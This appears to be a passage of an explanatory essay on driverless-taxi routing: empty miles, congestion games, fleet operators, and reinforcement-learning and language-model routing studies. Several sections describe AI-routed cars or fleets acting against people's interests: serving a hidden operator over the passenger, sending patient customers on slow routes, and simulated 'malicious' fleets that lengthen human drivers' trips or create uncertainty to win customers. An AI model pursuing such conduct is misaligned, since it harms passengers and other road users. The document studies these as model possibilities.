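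In July 2026, Open Plans, which campaigns for less driving in New York City, and a transport research programme at the city's Hunter College reached a less favourable conclusion in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. They calculated that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for ride-hailing cars in New York. Waymo's cars therefore drive 45% more empty miles, and 14.8% more miles in total (1.71 compared with 1.49), for each mile with a passenger.

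The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The 0.71 figure comes to 42% of all miles, close to Abdelhalim's figure for Waymo. The studies differ in their figures for human drivers, since New York's ride-hailing cars run empty for 33% of their miles, compared with the 40% or more that Abdelhalim used. Whether driverless taxis run empty for a larger share of their miles than the cars they replace thus depends on the city, and a comparison between Californian and New York streets can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the place.

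Scarce parking could raise the New York figure. The researchers estimate that Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked, and that each percentage-point drop in that share adds 1.5% to their empty miles. If they could park for only 33% of their waiting time, they would drive 37% more empty miles, or about 0.97 for each passenger mile.

Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher disputed the premise, telling Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty driving in California is falling as the fleet becomes more efficient, and that nobody should expect Waymo to replace the whole New York fleet. Waymo has about 3,500 cars nationwide, while more than 100,000 people drive for-hire vehicles in New York City. Teicher agreed that parking at the kerb reduces empty miles, and said Waymo has a particular reason to reduce them because it owns its cars. Abdelhalim's data support part of this reply.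 Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the period, but the empty share of all miles has hardly changed since mid-2025, and the number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month.

An empty car takes up as much road as a full one, so it delays everyone else just as much. If New York added 2,000 driverless taxis and none of the existing ones left, researchers estimate that vehicles would drive 293,800 more miles a day. Even Streetsblog NYC, which is critical of robotaxis, called the likely increase in traffic "not massive".

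### Why an empty car might prefer a jam

Privately owned cars could drive empty to avoid parking fees. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019), transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball pointed out that after dropping off its owner, a self-driving car can look for free parking further away, go home, or drive around until the owner calls. An owner who wants to save money will let it drive around if that costs less than parking.

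The cost of driving around depends mostly on distance, and a car covers less distance per hour in slow traffic. If driving costs 20 cents a mile, an hour of circling costs $3 at 15 miles an hour but 40 cents at 2 miles an hour. An empty car that minimises its owner's bill should therefore look for the most congested street it can find.

When an empty car joins a slow street, it makes the traffic even slower, which suits any other empty cars there. This reverses the usual route choice game, because two empty cars choosing between two streets would both rather share one. They don't need to communicate to do this, since each can head for the slow traffic. Their choices help each other but delay everyone who is trying to get somewhere.

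Millard-Ball simulated traffic in downtown San Francisco and estimated that about 2,000 circling cars could slow it to less than 2 miles an hour. He also concluded that self-driving cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres, partly because people now deterred by the price of parking would start to drive there.

The argument applies best to a car whose owner will be in the office all day. Someone who might need the car at short notice wouldn't want it stuck in a jam. A taxi company loses fares when its cars are slow to reach customers, so it has less to gain from congestion and would usually do better to park. Owners can't yet send their cars off alone, so nobody has observed this behaviour on real streets. Tesla's plan for 2027 allows unsupervised driving only within its own taxi fleet.

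An experiment with chauffeurs gives some idea of how people might use an empty car. For *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning a self-driving car. Their cars' mileage rose by 83%, and about a fifth of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur inside. The sample was tiny and the chauffeur was free, but the participants clearly found errands for their cars to run without them.

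### A misunderstanding or another master?

A passenger can't easily tell why the car took the wrong road. In the two-car game, the first car's maker may have assumed that everyone wants the fast road, or an operator may want the car near an autobahn exit for its next customer. The scores could be the same in both cases, and the car's individual alignment would then be 0.24 in both.

The right fix depends on why the objectives differ. If the car has misread its passenger, better information solves the problem. For example, the passenger taps a button marked "scenic", the car takes the beachfront, and both passengers get their best outcome. If the car serves an operator, the button helps only if the operator has a reason to respect the passenger's choice, such as a payment, a competitor or a legal duty.

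More information about a passenger can hurt that passenger if the car serves somebody else. An operator that learned which customers don't mind delays could send them on the slow routes that are cheapest for it, and keep the fast routes for people who complain. Passengers who foresee this may hide their patience, much as Dube's principals exaggerate their wishes to get a better result.

Some differences between a car's objective and its passenger's may be mistakes, while others serve someone else. Tesla's software learns route preferences from its whole fleet, so its routes could suit an owner with unusual tastes poorly without benefiting anyone. When Waymo chooses a dropoff spot that suits the car, the choice may serve the operator, although the passenger also benefits if the car doesn't have to block traffic. The freeway ban serves construction workers and other road users. An empty car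 circling to avoid a parking fee could be doing exactly what its owner wants, so aligning it more closely with its owner would not help the people behind it.

### What a rider can change

A driver can reject a suggested road at any junction. Waze also lets drivers avoid highways, tolls and ferries, with settings much like Tesla's (*Avoid toll roads, ferries, and freeways*). A passenger in a driverless taxi has the most influence over the route before the ride starts. When Waymo introduced freeway trips in 2025, it notified riders before they confirmed a trip if the route wouldn't use the freeway, according to LAist.

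After that, a rider can change where the car goes but has little say in how it gets there. Waymo's riders can change the destination, add up to four stops, or tell the car to move a little further ahead at the dropoff (*Announcements*). They can also end the ride early by tapping "Pull over". In July 2026, Waymo presented a voice assistant, built on Google's Gemini model, for its new Ojai vehicle. Riders can talk to the assistant about the route and ask it to pull over, but Waymo notes in *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) that the assistant has no other control over the car's movement or routing.

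Passengers can choose a road indirectly by adding a stop. Riders may stay in the car for up to five minutes at a stop, so a passenger who wanted the beachfront could add a stop there, for a small fee, to make the car drive along it. This works only on roads that the car may use. In late November 2026, adding a stop could not have put a Waymo passenger on the freeway.

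## What happens when fleets and learning algorithms choose the routes?

An operator that routes hundreds of cars has a reason to keep them from delaying one another, because its own customers lose time. It loses nothing when one of its cars delays a stranger, so it takes account of the extra delay each car causes only when that delay falls on its own fleet.

Suppose one operator runs 400 of the 1,000 cars on Pigou's roads and minimises its fleet's total travel time, while the other 600 drivers choose for themselves. All 600 take the narrow road. If the whole fleet joined them, every trip would take a minute. The operator does better by sending 200 cars down each road, so the narrow road carries 800 cars and takes 0.8 minutes.

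Moving one more car to the wide road would add 0.2 minutes to its passenger's trip and save the fleet's other cars about 0.2 minutes in total, so the operator stops there. It would also save the 600 independent drivers 0.6 minutes in total, but the operator doesn't count that.

Total travel time falls from 1,000 driver-minutes to 840, though the lowest possible total is 750. The independent drivers gain most, since they now all arrive in 0.8 minutes. The fleet's passengers average 0.9 minutes, and half of them still spend a full minute on the wide road.

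### Dividing the traffic among operators

*Fighting for Routes* (2023) studies "network control games", in which several route planners, such as competing robotaxi companies, each minimise the travel time of only their own share of the traffic. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 cars, divided equally among the operators, on Pigou's roads. The last column uses the steeper version of the narrow road, where delay grows with the fourth power of traffic.

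| Operators | Total time, linear delay | Total time, fourth-power delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 465 |
| 2 | 778 | 493 |
| 3 | 813 | 538 |
| 10 | 917 | 737 |
| Every car for itself | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A single operator reaches the system optimum because all the delay falls on its own cars. As the number of operators grows, each ignores a larger share of the delay it causes, and with very many operators the traffic returns to the user equilibrium. Two or three companies would still waste far less time than a thousand independent drivers, especially on the steeper road.

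On these roads, the loss is greatest when the operators are similar in size. With two operators and linear delay, the total is 778 driver-minutes as long as each has at least a third of the cars. If one has only 200 cars, it sends them all down the narrow road, as selfish drivers would. The other sends half of its 800 cars there, and the total falls to 760.

That uneven split is unlikely to last if passengers can choose their operator. The small company's passengers all arrive in 0.6 minutes, while the large company's average 0.8 because half of them take the wide road. Passengers who care about time will move to the small company until the two companies are equal, which will return the total to 778. *Fighting for Routes* concludes that letting vehicles choose their planner leads to the least efficient division of traffic.

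The paper also tested planners that learned by trial and error on a Braess network. With linear delays, the lowest possible total cost was 150 and the worst was 200. In runs of 100 rounds with one, two or three planners, total costs ended up close to the theory's predictions. Software that learns to serve its own customers well can therefore learn the inefficient equilibrium.

However, the theory in *Fighting for Routes* uses the wrong potential function. The paper states that every network control game is a potential game, with the same potential as for selfish drivers, the total area under the roads' delay curves. On Pigou's roads, that potential is lowest when all 1,000 cars take the narrow road, but the paper also says that a single operator would split them evenly.

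For linear delays, a correct potential does exist. If operator r has xᵣ cars on a road, and the road carries X cars in all and takes aX + b minutes, the road contributes

½a · (X² + Σᵣ xᵣ²) + bX.

With one operator, the two squares are equal and the expression is the total travel time. With many tiny operators, the sum of their squares almost vanishes, which leaves the potential for selfish drivers. In this sense, the operators' equilibrium lies between the system optimum and the user equilibrium. When delay curves aren't straight lines, operators of different sizes generally have no exact potential. The totals in the table don't depend on a potential existing, because they come directly from each operator's own minimisation.

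### When a merger slows everyone down

A merged fleet can push its congestion onto people outside it, so bringing cars under common control doesn't always help, even if one operator is better than two on Pigou's roads.

Suppose 800 cars can take a northern or a southern road, while another 400 must take the southern one. Each road takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. If the 800 choose independently, 600 of them go north and 200 go south. Both roads then carry 600 cars and take six minutes, and this split is also the system optimum.

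Now a single company takes over the 800 cars. On the northern road, its cars delay only each other, but on the southern road, much of the delay they cause falls on the other 400 cars. The company therefore moves 100 cars south.

| | 800 independent cars | One fleet of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the northern road | 600 | 500 |
| Cars on the southern road | 600 | 700 |
| Total time of the 800 | 4,800 | 4,600 |
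| Total time of the other 400 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Total time of all | 7,200 | 7,400 |

The fleet saves 200 car-minutes but adds 400 to everyone else's trips. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, building on a 1991 paper by Catoni and Pallottino, showed in 2009 that a merger can even lengthen the merged cars' trips when other traffic changes its routes in response.

The example also limits how widely the result about equal shares in *Fighting for Routes* applies. The paper extends that result from Pigou's roads to all networks on the ground that the layout of the roads doesn't affect the worst case. That is true for individual drivers, but not for fleets. If two operators here each ran half of each group, they would settle on 600 cars per road and waste nothing. The waste depends on the fleet's size and on who else uses the roads where the fleet can save itself time.

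### A fleet among human drivers

Real drivers don't always take the quickest route, which gives a fleet another way to gain. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 commuters who cross a river by one of two routes. (CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles.) Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but fills up quickly. Route B takes 15 minutes and has more room.

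Each day, a simulated driver's estimate of the travel time on the route just taken moves a fifth of the way towards that day's actual time. Each driver also has a fixed personal liking for one route or the other, and occasionally chooses at random. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces a share of the drivers, from none to all. Each day, the fleet's operator predicts exactly how many people will take each route, then assigns its cars. The researchers gave the operator five different aims and compared travel times before the fleet was introduced with those in the last 100 of the 400 days.

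| Aim | What the operator pursues | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Short trips for its own cars | Fleet gains, human drivers lose | Both gain, human drivers more |
| Social | Short trips for everyone | Fleet loses, human drivers gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
| Altruistic | Short trips for human drivers | Fleet loses, human drivers gain | Fleet loses heavily |
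| Malicious | Long trips for human drivers | Much as with a selfish fleet | Travel times can swing, and everyone can lose |
| Disruptive | Long trips for human drivers, with some regard for its own | Much as with a selfish fleet | Much as with a malicious fleet |

When the selfish fleet makes up less than about a quarter of all cars, it shortens its own trips but lengthens human drivers' trips. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, even a small fleet helped the other drivers. The difference comes from how people choose. Pigou's drivers all take the quicker road, so a fleet can gain only by moving cars away from it. Jamróz and colleagues' commuters choose partly by taste. By a rough calculation from the model's settings, about two thirds of them choose route A, which then takes around 14 minutes, against more than 17 on route B. A small fleet sends all its cars down route A, which slows the people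 already there.

A large fleet can't do that without causing jams for its own cars. When it runs every car, it sends about 60% of them down route A, and the average trip takes 14.8 minutes. But the trip takes about 12 minutes on route A and about 19 on route B, which the researchers describe as a loss of equity. An operator can therefore keep the average trip short by sending two in five passengers on a route that none of them would choose to save time.

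When people chose routes more strictly by travel time, the selfish fleet had less to exploit, and human drivers could gain even more than the fleet's passengers did. In very heavy traffic, it hardly mattered who was in the fleet, which fits the theory that better routing saves only a small fraction of travel time in such conditions.

The researchers suggest a commercial motive for harming human drivers. A company doesn't need to offer a fast trip if it can make the alternative slower. In a further experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet depending on which option offered the better trip. The malicious and disruptive fleets gained the largest market shares, the selfish fleet did slightly better than the social one, and the altruistic fleet attracted the fewest drivers.

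*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) studies fleets that choose routes to win customers. Such a fleet can vary the congestion on a route unpredictably, so that it is fast on some days and slow on others, with little in between. The operator knows in advance which days will be slow, but independent drivers don't. Joining the fleet therefore gives them a better trip on average, even though the fleet created the uncertainty.

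These are possibilities in a model, and there is no evidence that any operator behaves this way. The model also assumes that the operator has perfect foresight, which no real company has. Jamróz and colleagues argue that a real city's many routes would give a fleet even more opportunities but also make the best strategy harder to find. The results for small fleets are the relevant ones for now, because even Waymo's fleet is still small.

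### How a car learns a route

An operator in a real city can't calculate the best routes with a formula, because thousands of cars choose among hundreds of routes and each choice affects the others. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many programs learn this way at once in a shared environment.

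Much of the research on routing in mixed traffic comes from one group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, which includes Jamróz. Each trial, or episode, in the group's simulations is one day of commuting, during which each car makes a single decision.

The cars depart in order. When a self-driving car's turn comes, it receives an observation of the routes other vehicles have taken so far that day. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), the observation covers only the last five minutes and only vehicles making the same trip. It counts self-driving and human-driven vehicles separately and gives more weight to recent departures. The car then picks one of three routes and keeps to it. The traffic simulator SUMO calculates how all the vehicles move and how long each trip takes.

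The reward comes from those travel times:

r = φ₁ · own time + φ₂ · own group's average + φ₃ · other group's average + φ₄ · everyone's average.

The car learns to make this number as small as possible, so the number works more like a penalty. The weights φ define the car's objective. A selfish car has a weight of 1 on its own travel time and 0 on everything else. A malicious car has a weight of −1 on the human drivers' average travel time, so its penalty falls as their trips get longer.

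In this study, each car used deep Q-learning, in which a small neural network estimated the result of each route from what the car observed. At first, the car picked a route at random 99% of the time, because it couldn't learn about routes it never tried. Otherwise, it took the route with the best estimate. The share of random choices shrank by 0.2% a day.

The method works best when the same action in the same situation keeps leading to similar results. When many cars learn at once, the results change because the cars change routes in response to what they learn. Suppose 100 cars choose between two identical roads that take a minute for every ten cars on them. Yesterday, 60 took the northern road and needed six minutes, while 40 took the southern road and needed four. If every car correctly learns that the southern road was faster and takes it today, all 100 will need ten minutes.

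Cars that explore and adjust slowly avoid such extreme swings, but their experience still goes out of date as other cars learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Human drivers add to it when they change their habits in response to the cars. Travel times can also vary by chance from day to day, even when no one changes route. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) reproduces this variation by changing the simulator's random seed, the number used to generate chance events.

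Rewarding cars for the whole group's result also makes it hard to tell how much each car contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. If a car's reward is the average travel time of 1,000 drivers, its own choice changes that average only slightly, and the effect is easily lost among everyone else's. Some algorithms address this during training. One of them, QMIX, estimates a value for each car's choice and combines these into a value for the whole group, so that a higher value for one car never lowers the group's. Each car can then pick the choice with its highest estimated value, and together these choices also have the highest estimated value for the group.

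### Twenty-two drivers and twenty-two years

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested standard algorithms on a network with two routes and 22 drivers, 10 of whom were replaced by learning cars. A person could work out the best division of traffic by hand, but only two of the algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on a solution. Both adjust a car's probability of choosing each route in small steps.

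A training run of 8,000 episodes finishes quickly in a simulator, but on real streets, with one commute a day, it would take almost 22 years. An operator would therefore have to do most of the training in simulation, but nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes and react to the cars. Training on real roads would also mean experimenting on other people's commutes.

A later version of the paper, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, adds tests on complex networks and reaches similar conclusions. In *Position*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues call on cities to work with researchers to monitor the routing algorithms that car companies propose. Their warning depends on their stated assumption that companies will use this kind of learning to route their cars. Waymo discloses so little about its routing that outsiders can't tell whether the assumption holds for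 it.

### What six kinds of reward did to one town

In the study of collective behaviours, Akman and colleagues simulated a road network from Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They let 1,200 human drivers learn for 1,000 days, then replaced 377 of them with self-driving cars. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the people kept their old habits, and both groups then learned together for another 2,000 days. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each of six rewards and averaged the results. The table shows the change in average travel time, so a minus sign means shorter trips.

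| Reward | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: own time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative: own time and the fleet's | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive: own time, against the humans' | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social: own time and everyone's | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic: everyone's time only | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
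| Malicious: against the humans' time only | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The first four rewards gave almost the same result. The cars crowded onto the best routes, and some people moved to worse ones. Even the social cars, whose reward gave everyone's time as much weight as their own, slowed human drivers slightly.

Cars with the altruistic reward were trained to reduce everyone's average travel time, whereas the altruistic aim in Jamróz and colleagues' study counted only human drivers. The objective was sound, yet these cars made traffic 7% slower overall because of a fault in the learning. In the terms of delegation games, this was a problem of capability, not alignment. One car can barely affect everyone's average time, so the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out how much each car's choices contributed to the result, probably explains much of the failure. Later experiments,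 including *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), give each car a reward closer to the delay that car causes.

Unexpectedly, more of the malicious cars took the longest of three routes on one trip, apparently because it has the right of way at a few junctions, where cars on it can hold up people waiting to join from the other routes. Human drivers' trips took 5% longer, but the malicious cars' own trips took 36% longer, so this would be a poor way to win customers.

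The gain of 4% to 5% for the ordinary rewards depends on how well the simulated people choose routes, and the model of their choices makes them fairly careless. If that model measures time in minutes, as the study's list of travel times does, a typical driver choosing between two routes takes one that is a minute faster only about 62% of the time. A minute is a large difference, because the trips last between one and three minutes on empty roads. More attentive human drivers might have achieved part of the same gain.

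### How often learned routes beat human choices

The group then built tools for repeating such experiments in other places. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that connects learning algorithms to the traffic simulator and includes 11 road networks. The self-driving cars accelerate and keep their distance exactly as human drivers do, so any difference in travel time comes only from route choice.

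Their results varied with the setting. In Ingolstadt, selfish cars replaced 20 of 100 human drivers, and independent Q-learning, in which each car learns separately, worked best. In Cologne, malicious cars with a shared reward replaced 40 of 100, and an algorithm that adds up the cars' individual estimates worked best. The malicious cars in Cologne arrived sooner while making human drivers later, whereas in Csömör, delaying human drivers had made the malicious cars much later too. In Manhattan, self-driving cars arrived sooner than human drivers with every reward tested, but their advantage shrank when their share of the traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%, because a good route saves less time as more of the fleet uses it.

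*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, is the largest comparison. It provides 29 real road networks with realistic patterns of trips. In its main test, simulated people learn their routes for 200 days, and then 40% of them let self-driving cars choose for them. The cars train for 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of commuting, before a test of 100 days.

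*URB* tested four algorithms in three towns. Only QMIX did better than the simulated human drivers, and only in two out of three runs in the French town of St. Arnoult. People who kept driving themselves had longer trips in every case. Akman, Psarou and colleagues add in their conference slides, *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, that many of the algorithms hardly beat a baseline that picks routes at random.

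This result weakens both the hopes and the fears about learning fleets. Jamróz and colleagues' operator could exploit human drivers because it knew exactly what they would do and could calculate the best reply. The learning cars in the benchmark had to discover a strategy, and mostly failed. Human drivers still lost time, so a fleet can make traffic worse for others without being good at routing.

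The benchmark tested general-purpose algorithms, and a company might do better with methods designed for traffic or with its own data. The human baseline is also a model, and it may be harder to beat than real people, who often don't take the fastest route. Most of these studies come from one group and share its simulator and models of human choice, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would.

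### Language models on the road

A language model can choose a route without thousands of days of practice because it can reason from a description of the roads. Researchers have begun to use such models both to simulate human travellers and to study how the models themselves choose routes.

*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers. In one scenario, they choose among three routes that all take 30 minutes on average but differ in how much that time varies. The most variable takes 12 minutes on a very good day and 48 on a very bad one, while the steadiest always takes between 24 and 36. Minimising average time gives no reason to prefer any route, so the choices reveal an attitude to risk. If such simulations match real people closely, they could provide the realistic human drivers needed to train a fleet.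 But each simulated traveller chooses independently, and a route doesn't slow down when more of them take it, so the scenario tests individual decisions and isn't a route choice game.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studies AI agents and people in a route choice game. The same warning led people to take the emptier road and AI agents to avoid it.

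The agents may have expected everyone else to head for the emptier road and tried to avoid the rush. That is sensible for one car among human drivers who do take the emptier road, because the crowded one may then clear. If most cars run the same model, though, they will all choose the crowded road together. A shared model can make cars predictable to one another, but it also makes them likely to choose the same route, and avoiding congestion requires some of them to choose differently.

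### Rewards made only of minutes

Every reward in the Kraków group's simulations consists of travel times. Whether a car counts as selfish, social or malicious depends only on whose travel times its reward adds or subtracts. A car gets the same reward for two trips that take equally long, even if its passenger strongly prefers one of the roads.

Jamróz and colleagues come closest to including the passenger. Their simulated people have preferences between routes A and B, which they follow when they drive. Once someone joins the fleet, the operator ignores those preferences. It decides how many cars to send each way and assigns them at random, so a passenger who dislikes route A may well be sent there. In the experiment where people can leave the fleet, their preferences affect whether they stay, but not which route the operator assigns them.

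These studies can therefore show that a fleet saves time or delays other drivers, but not whether its passengers got the trips they wanted. The rewards also leave out the operator's own reasons for preferring a route, such as energy costs or the location of the next customer.

In the two-car game, an algorithm that successfully trained both cars together on their own scores could lead them to either AB or BA. A benchmark that recorded only those scores would rate the two results as equally good, although the passengers do much better in BA.

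## Does it help if each car counts the delay it causes to others?

Selfish routing wastes time because each car's objective leaves out the delay it causes to other people. One remedy is to put that delay in. Instead of minimising only its own travel time, a car can minimise

own travel time + β · delay it causes to everyone else.

The software's developer chooses β, the weight the car gives to delay it causes others. A car is selfish if β is 0, and if β is 1 it counts a minute lost by a stranger as much as a minute lost by its own passenger. A car with a positive β is considerate, though most of the research calls it "altruistic".

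### Considerate cars on Pigou's roads

When x cars share a road that takes t(x) minutes, one more car slows each of the others by about t′(x), the slope of the delay curve. A considerate car therefore counts the road as t(x) + β · x · t′(x). Pigou's narrow road takes x/1000 minutes, so the car counts it as (1 + β) · x/1000. The wide road never slows down and still counts as 1. If all 1,000 cars use the same weight, they settle where the two roads count the same:

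| Weight β | Cars on the narrow road | Total driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 800 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 778 |
| 1 | 500 | 750 |
| 2 | 333 | 778 |

Even a weight of a quarter on the delay a car causes to others removes almost two thirds of the avoidable delay. With a weight of 2, too few cars take the narrow road.

If every car gives full weight to the delay it causes others (β = 1), the system optimum is an equilibrium in any network. Each car then minimises its own time plus everyone else's, which is the total travel time. At the optimum no switch can lower that total, so no car gains by switching. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove the matching result for a single car that makes up a negligible share of the traffic. If it wants to lower the total, it should take the route with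 the lowest t(x) + x · t′(x). A toll equal to x · t′(x) would steer a selfish driver the same way.

### Two considerate cars and one autobahn

In the two-car game, the cars have scores instead of travel times, so β multiplies the other car's score. The results here were calculated from the game's payoffs and are not findings of the paper that introduced the game.

If both cars are on the autobahn, each has a total of 3 + 3β. A car that moved to the beachfront would have a total of 2 + 6β, because its own score would drop to 2 and the other's would rise to 6. Moving is better if β is above 1/3, so the jam is then no longer an equilibrium. The threshold is low because moving lowers a car's own score by one point and raises the other's by three.

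AB and BA are now both equilibria, and at β = 1 each car counts either one as 8. Neither car has a reason to prefer one to the other, so they still need a way to decide which car yields. If each picked a road independently at random, they would still usually end up on the same one.

The passengers are not indifferent between BA, where they average 5, and AB, where they average 3, but each car has learned to count the other *car's* score. At β = 1 the two cars have identical objectives, so their collective alignment rises from 0.35 to 1. The first car's individual alignment rises only from 0.24 to 0.37, and the second's falls from 0.90 to 0.74. The second car now counts AB as one of the two best outcomes, but its passenger doesn't.

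The cars could instead count the passengers' payoffs, each adding β times the other passenger's payoff to its own passenger's, but this makes it harder for them to leave AB for BA, which is better for both passengers. When each car served only its own passenger, AB was a weak equilibrium, and a 10% doubt about the other car was enough to make either one leave it. With any positive β, AB becomes strict, because the first car would delay the second passenger by moving to the beachfront, and the second car would delay the first passenger by moving to the autobahn. At β = 1, a 10% doubt no longer moves either car. The cars would have to switch together to reach BA, and counting the delay to the other passenger discourages each from switching first.

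### Why considerate cars can get stuck

The same thing can happen in larger games. In the earlier example with four cars and three towns, all four cars can get stuck on detours. The first car needs 3 minutes whether it keeps to its detour or goes direct, so a selfish car might well try the direct road and set off the route changes that clear the jam. But taking the direct road would at first delay the other three cars by a total of one minute, so a considerate first car stays on its detour.

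In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study individual cars with linear delays. If all cars give the same weight β, between 0 and 1, to the delay they cause others, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to (5 + 4β)/(2 + β) times the optimum. That limit rises from 5/2 for selfish cars (β = 0) to 3 for fully considerate ones (β = 1). The best equilibrium, however, improves, and at β = 1 it is the optimum. They explain that one car's change of route can affect many others, so a car that counts those effects will accept more traffic patterns than a selfish car would, including some very good and some very bad ones.

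The bad equilibria involve trips that combine several roads. If every car picks one road from the same set and none choose at random, full consideration makes every equilibrium optimal. If cars do choose at random, the loss can be large whatever weight they give to others' delay. Suppose 100 cars each pick one of 100 identical roads at random, and each road takes a minute per car on it. No car can do better by choosing differently, since all the roads look alike, but the expected total is 199 minutes, compared with 100 if each car had its own road.

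If all cars use the same β, there must be an equilibrium in which each car picks a single route. Rosenthal's method still proves this, with a potential that adds 1 − β times his original potential to β times the total travel time. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) gave each player its own level of altruism and found that this guarantee can then fail. Chen and colleagues note that it still holds for linear delays but may not for others.

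### When only some cars are considerate

For a long time, most cars on the road will have selfish drivers, but on Pigou's roads that doesn't matter much. If 400 of the 1,000 cars are fully considerate, all 400 take the wide road and the total falls from 1,000 driver-minutes to 760, compared with 840 when a fleet of 400 counted only its own cars' delay. With 500 considerate cars, traffic reaches the system optimum, whatever the other drivers do.

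Early work on considerate self-driving cars used parallel roads like these. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) defined altruism differently, as a willingness to accept a route that takes up to κ times as long as the quickest one. A planner then assigned the willing cars to routes. In a simulation with two residential roads, half the cars were self-driving and accepted trips up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest. Total delay fell from 297 in a badly congested selfish equilibrium to 69.

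Much of that improvement didn't need altruism, since the best selfish equilibrium already had a total of 136. The gap was wider with four roads, where moving from the congested equilibrium to the best selfish one cut the total from 599 to 200, and cars that tolerated trips 1.5 times as long brought it down only to 167. The researchers calculated where traffic could settle but didn't work out how to get it there.

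In more complicated settings, consideration can do only harm. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives an example with three roads. The version below has 1,000 cars and a slightly shorter detour, so that the result doesn't depend on a tie. Half the cars can't use the freeway, and only those cars become considerate.

| Road | Minutes with x cars | Cars when all are selfish | Cars when half are considerate |
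|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1.9 | 0 | 500 |
| Side road | x/500 | 500 | 500 |
| Freeway, closed to half the cars | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Total minutes | | 1,000 | 1,450 |

When everyone is selfish, the 500 cars without freeway access take the side road, the rest take the freeway, and every trip lasts a minute. If those 500 cars become fully considerate, each counts the side road as 2 minutes, one for its own trip and one for the delay it causes others. The detour counts as 1.9 minutes, so they switch to it. As the side road clears, selfish drivers move over from the freeway until the side road takes a minute again.

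Nobody has gained anything, since the selfish drivers still need a minute and the considerate cars need almost two. The freeway is empty. The considerate cars wrongly assumed that everyone else would keep to their routes. They would have eased congestion on the side road by leaving it if nobody had taken their places.

In Brown's version, the detour takes twice as long as the other roads, and total travel time can rise by 50%. That is the worst possible case for linear delays in the kind of network he studied. The increase can't be larger because selfish drivers, as a group, never end up with longer trips in these networks, and considerate cars at most double their old travel time. They accept no more than that because, with linear delays, a route's travel time plus the delay a car causes to others is at most twice the travel time alone. If half the cars double their travel time, the total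 rises by 50%.

With more considerate cars, the possible damage shrinks again, because fewer selfish drivers are left to fill the space that considerate cars leave, and it disappears when every car is considerate. For delays that grow with the pth power of traffic, the total can rise to as much as 1 + p/2 times that of fully selfish traffic, again when the cars are evenly split. With the usual fourth power, that factor is 3, which is larger than the price of anarchy, since the total for selfish traffic is at most 2.15 times the optimum.

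Unequal access to roads is plausible, since Waymo's cars have at times stayed off freeways that everyone else could use. But the example also requires a long detour that considerate cars are barely willing to take, and enough selfish drivers ready to replace them.

### Which road networks are safe

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found conditions that rule out this kind of harm. Making selfish cars fully considerate never raises total travel time if the network is series-parallel and every car can use every route through it. A network is series-parallel if you can build it by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side.

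The three-road example breaks the first condition. A banned turn is enough to break the second. Suppose 1,000 cars drive through two stages, and each stage offers a narrow road that takes x/500 minutes and a wide road that takes 1. A bypass around both stages takes 3 minutes. Nobody may take the wide road twice. (These delays reproduce, for 1,000 cars, the totals that Hill and Brown give for their own example.)

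When every car is selfish, half take a narrow road and then a wide one, the other half take a wide road and then a narrow one, and every trip takes 2 minutes. If half the cars become considerate, they count either route as 3 minutes because they include the delay they cause to others, so they are willing to take the 3-minute bypass. When they do, the selfish cars take both narrow roads and still need 2 minutes, and the total rises from 2,000 car-minutes to 2,500. If the city lifted the turn ban, the considerate cars could use the two wide roads instead, and the total would stay at 2,000.

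The guarantee is useful for a corridor with a few alternative roads. It doesn't cover a typical city, where cross streets connect the alternatives partway along, as the shortcut does in Braess's network. It also applies only when all the cars are making the same trip and each is either fully selfish or fully considerate.

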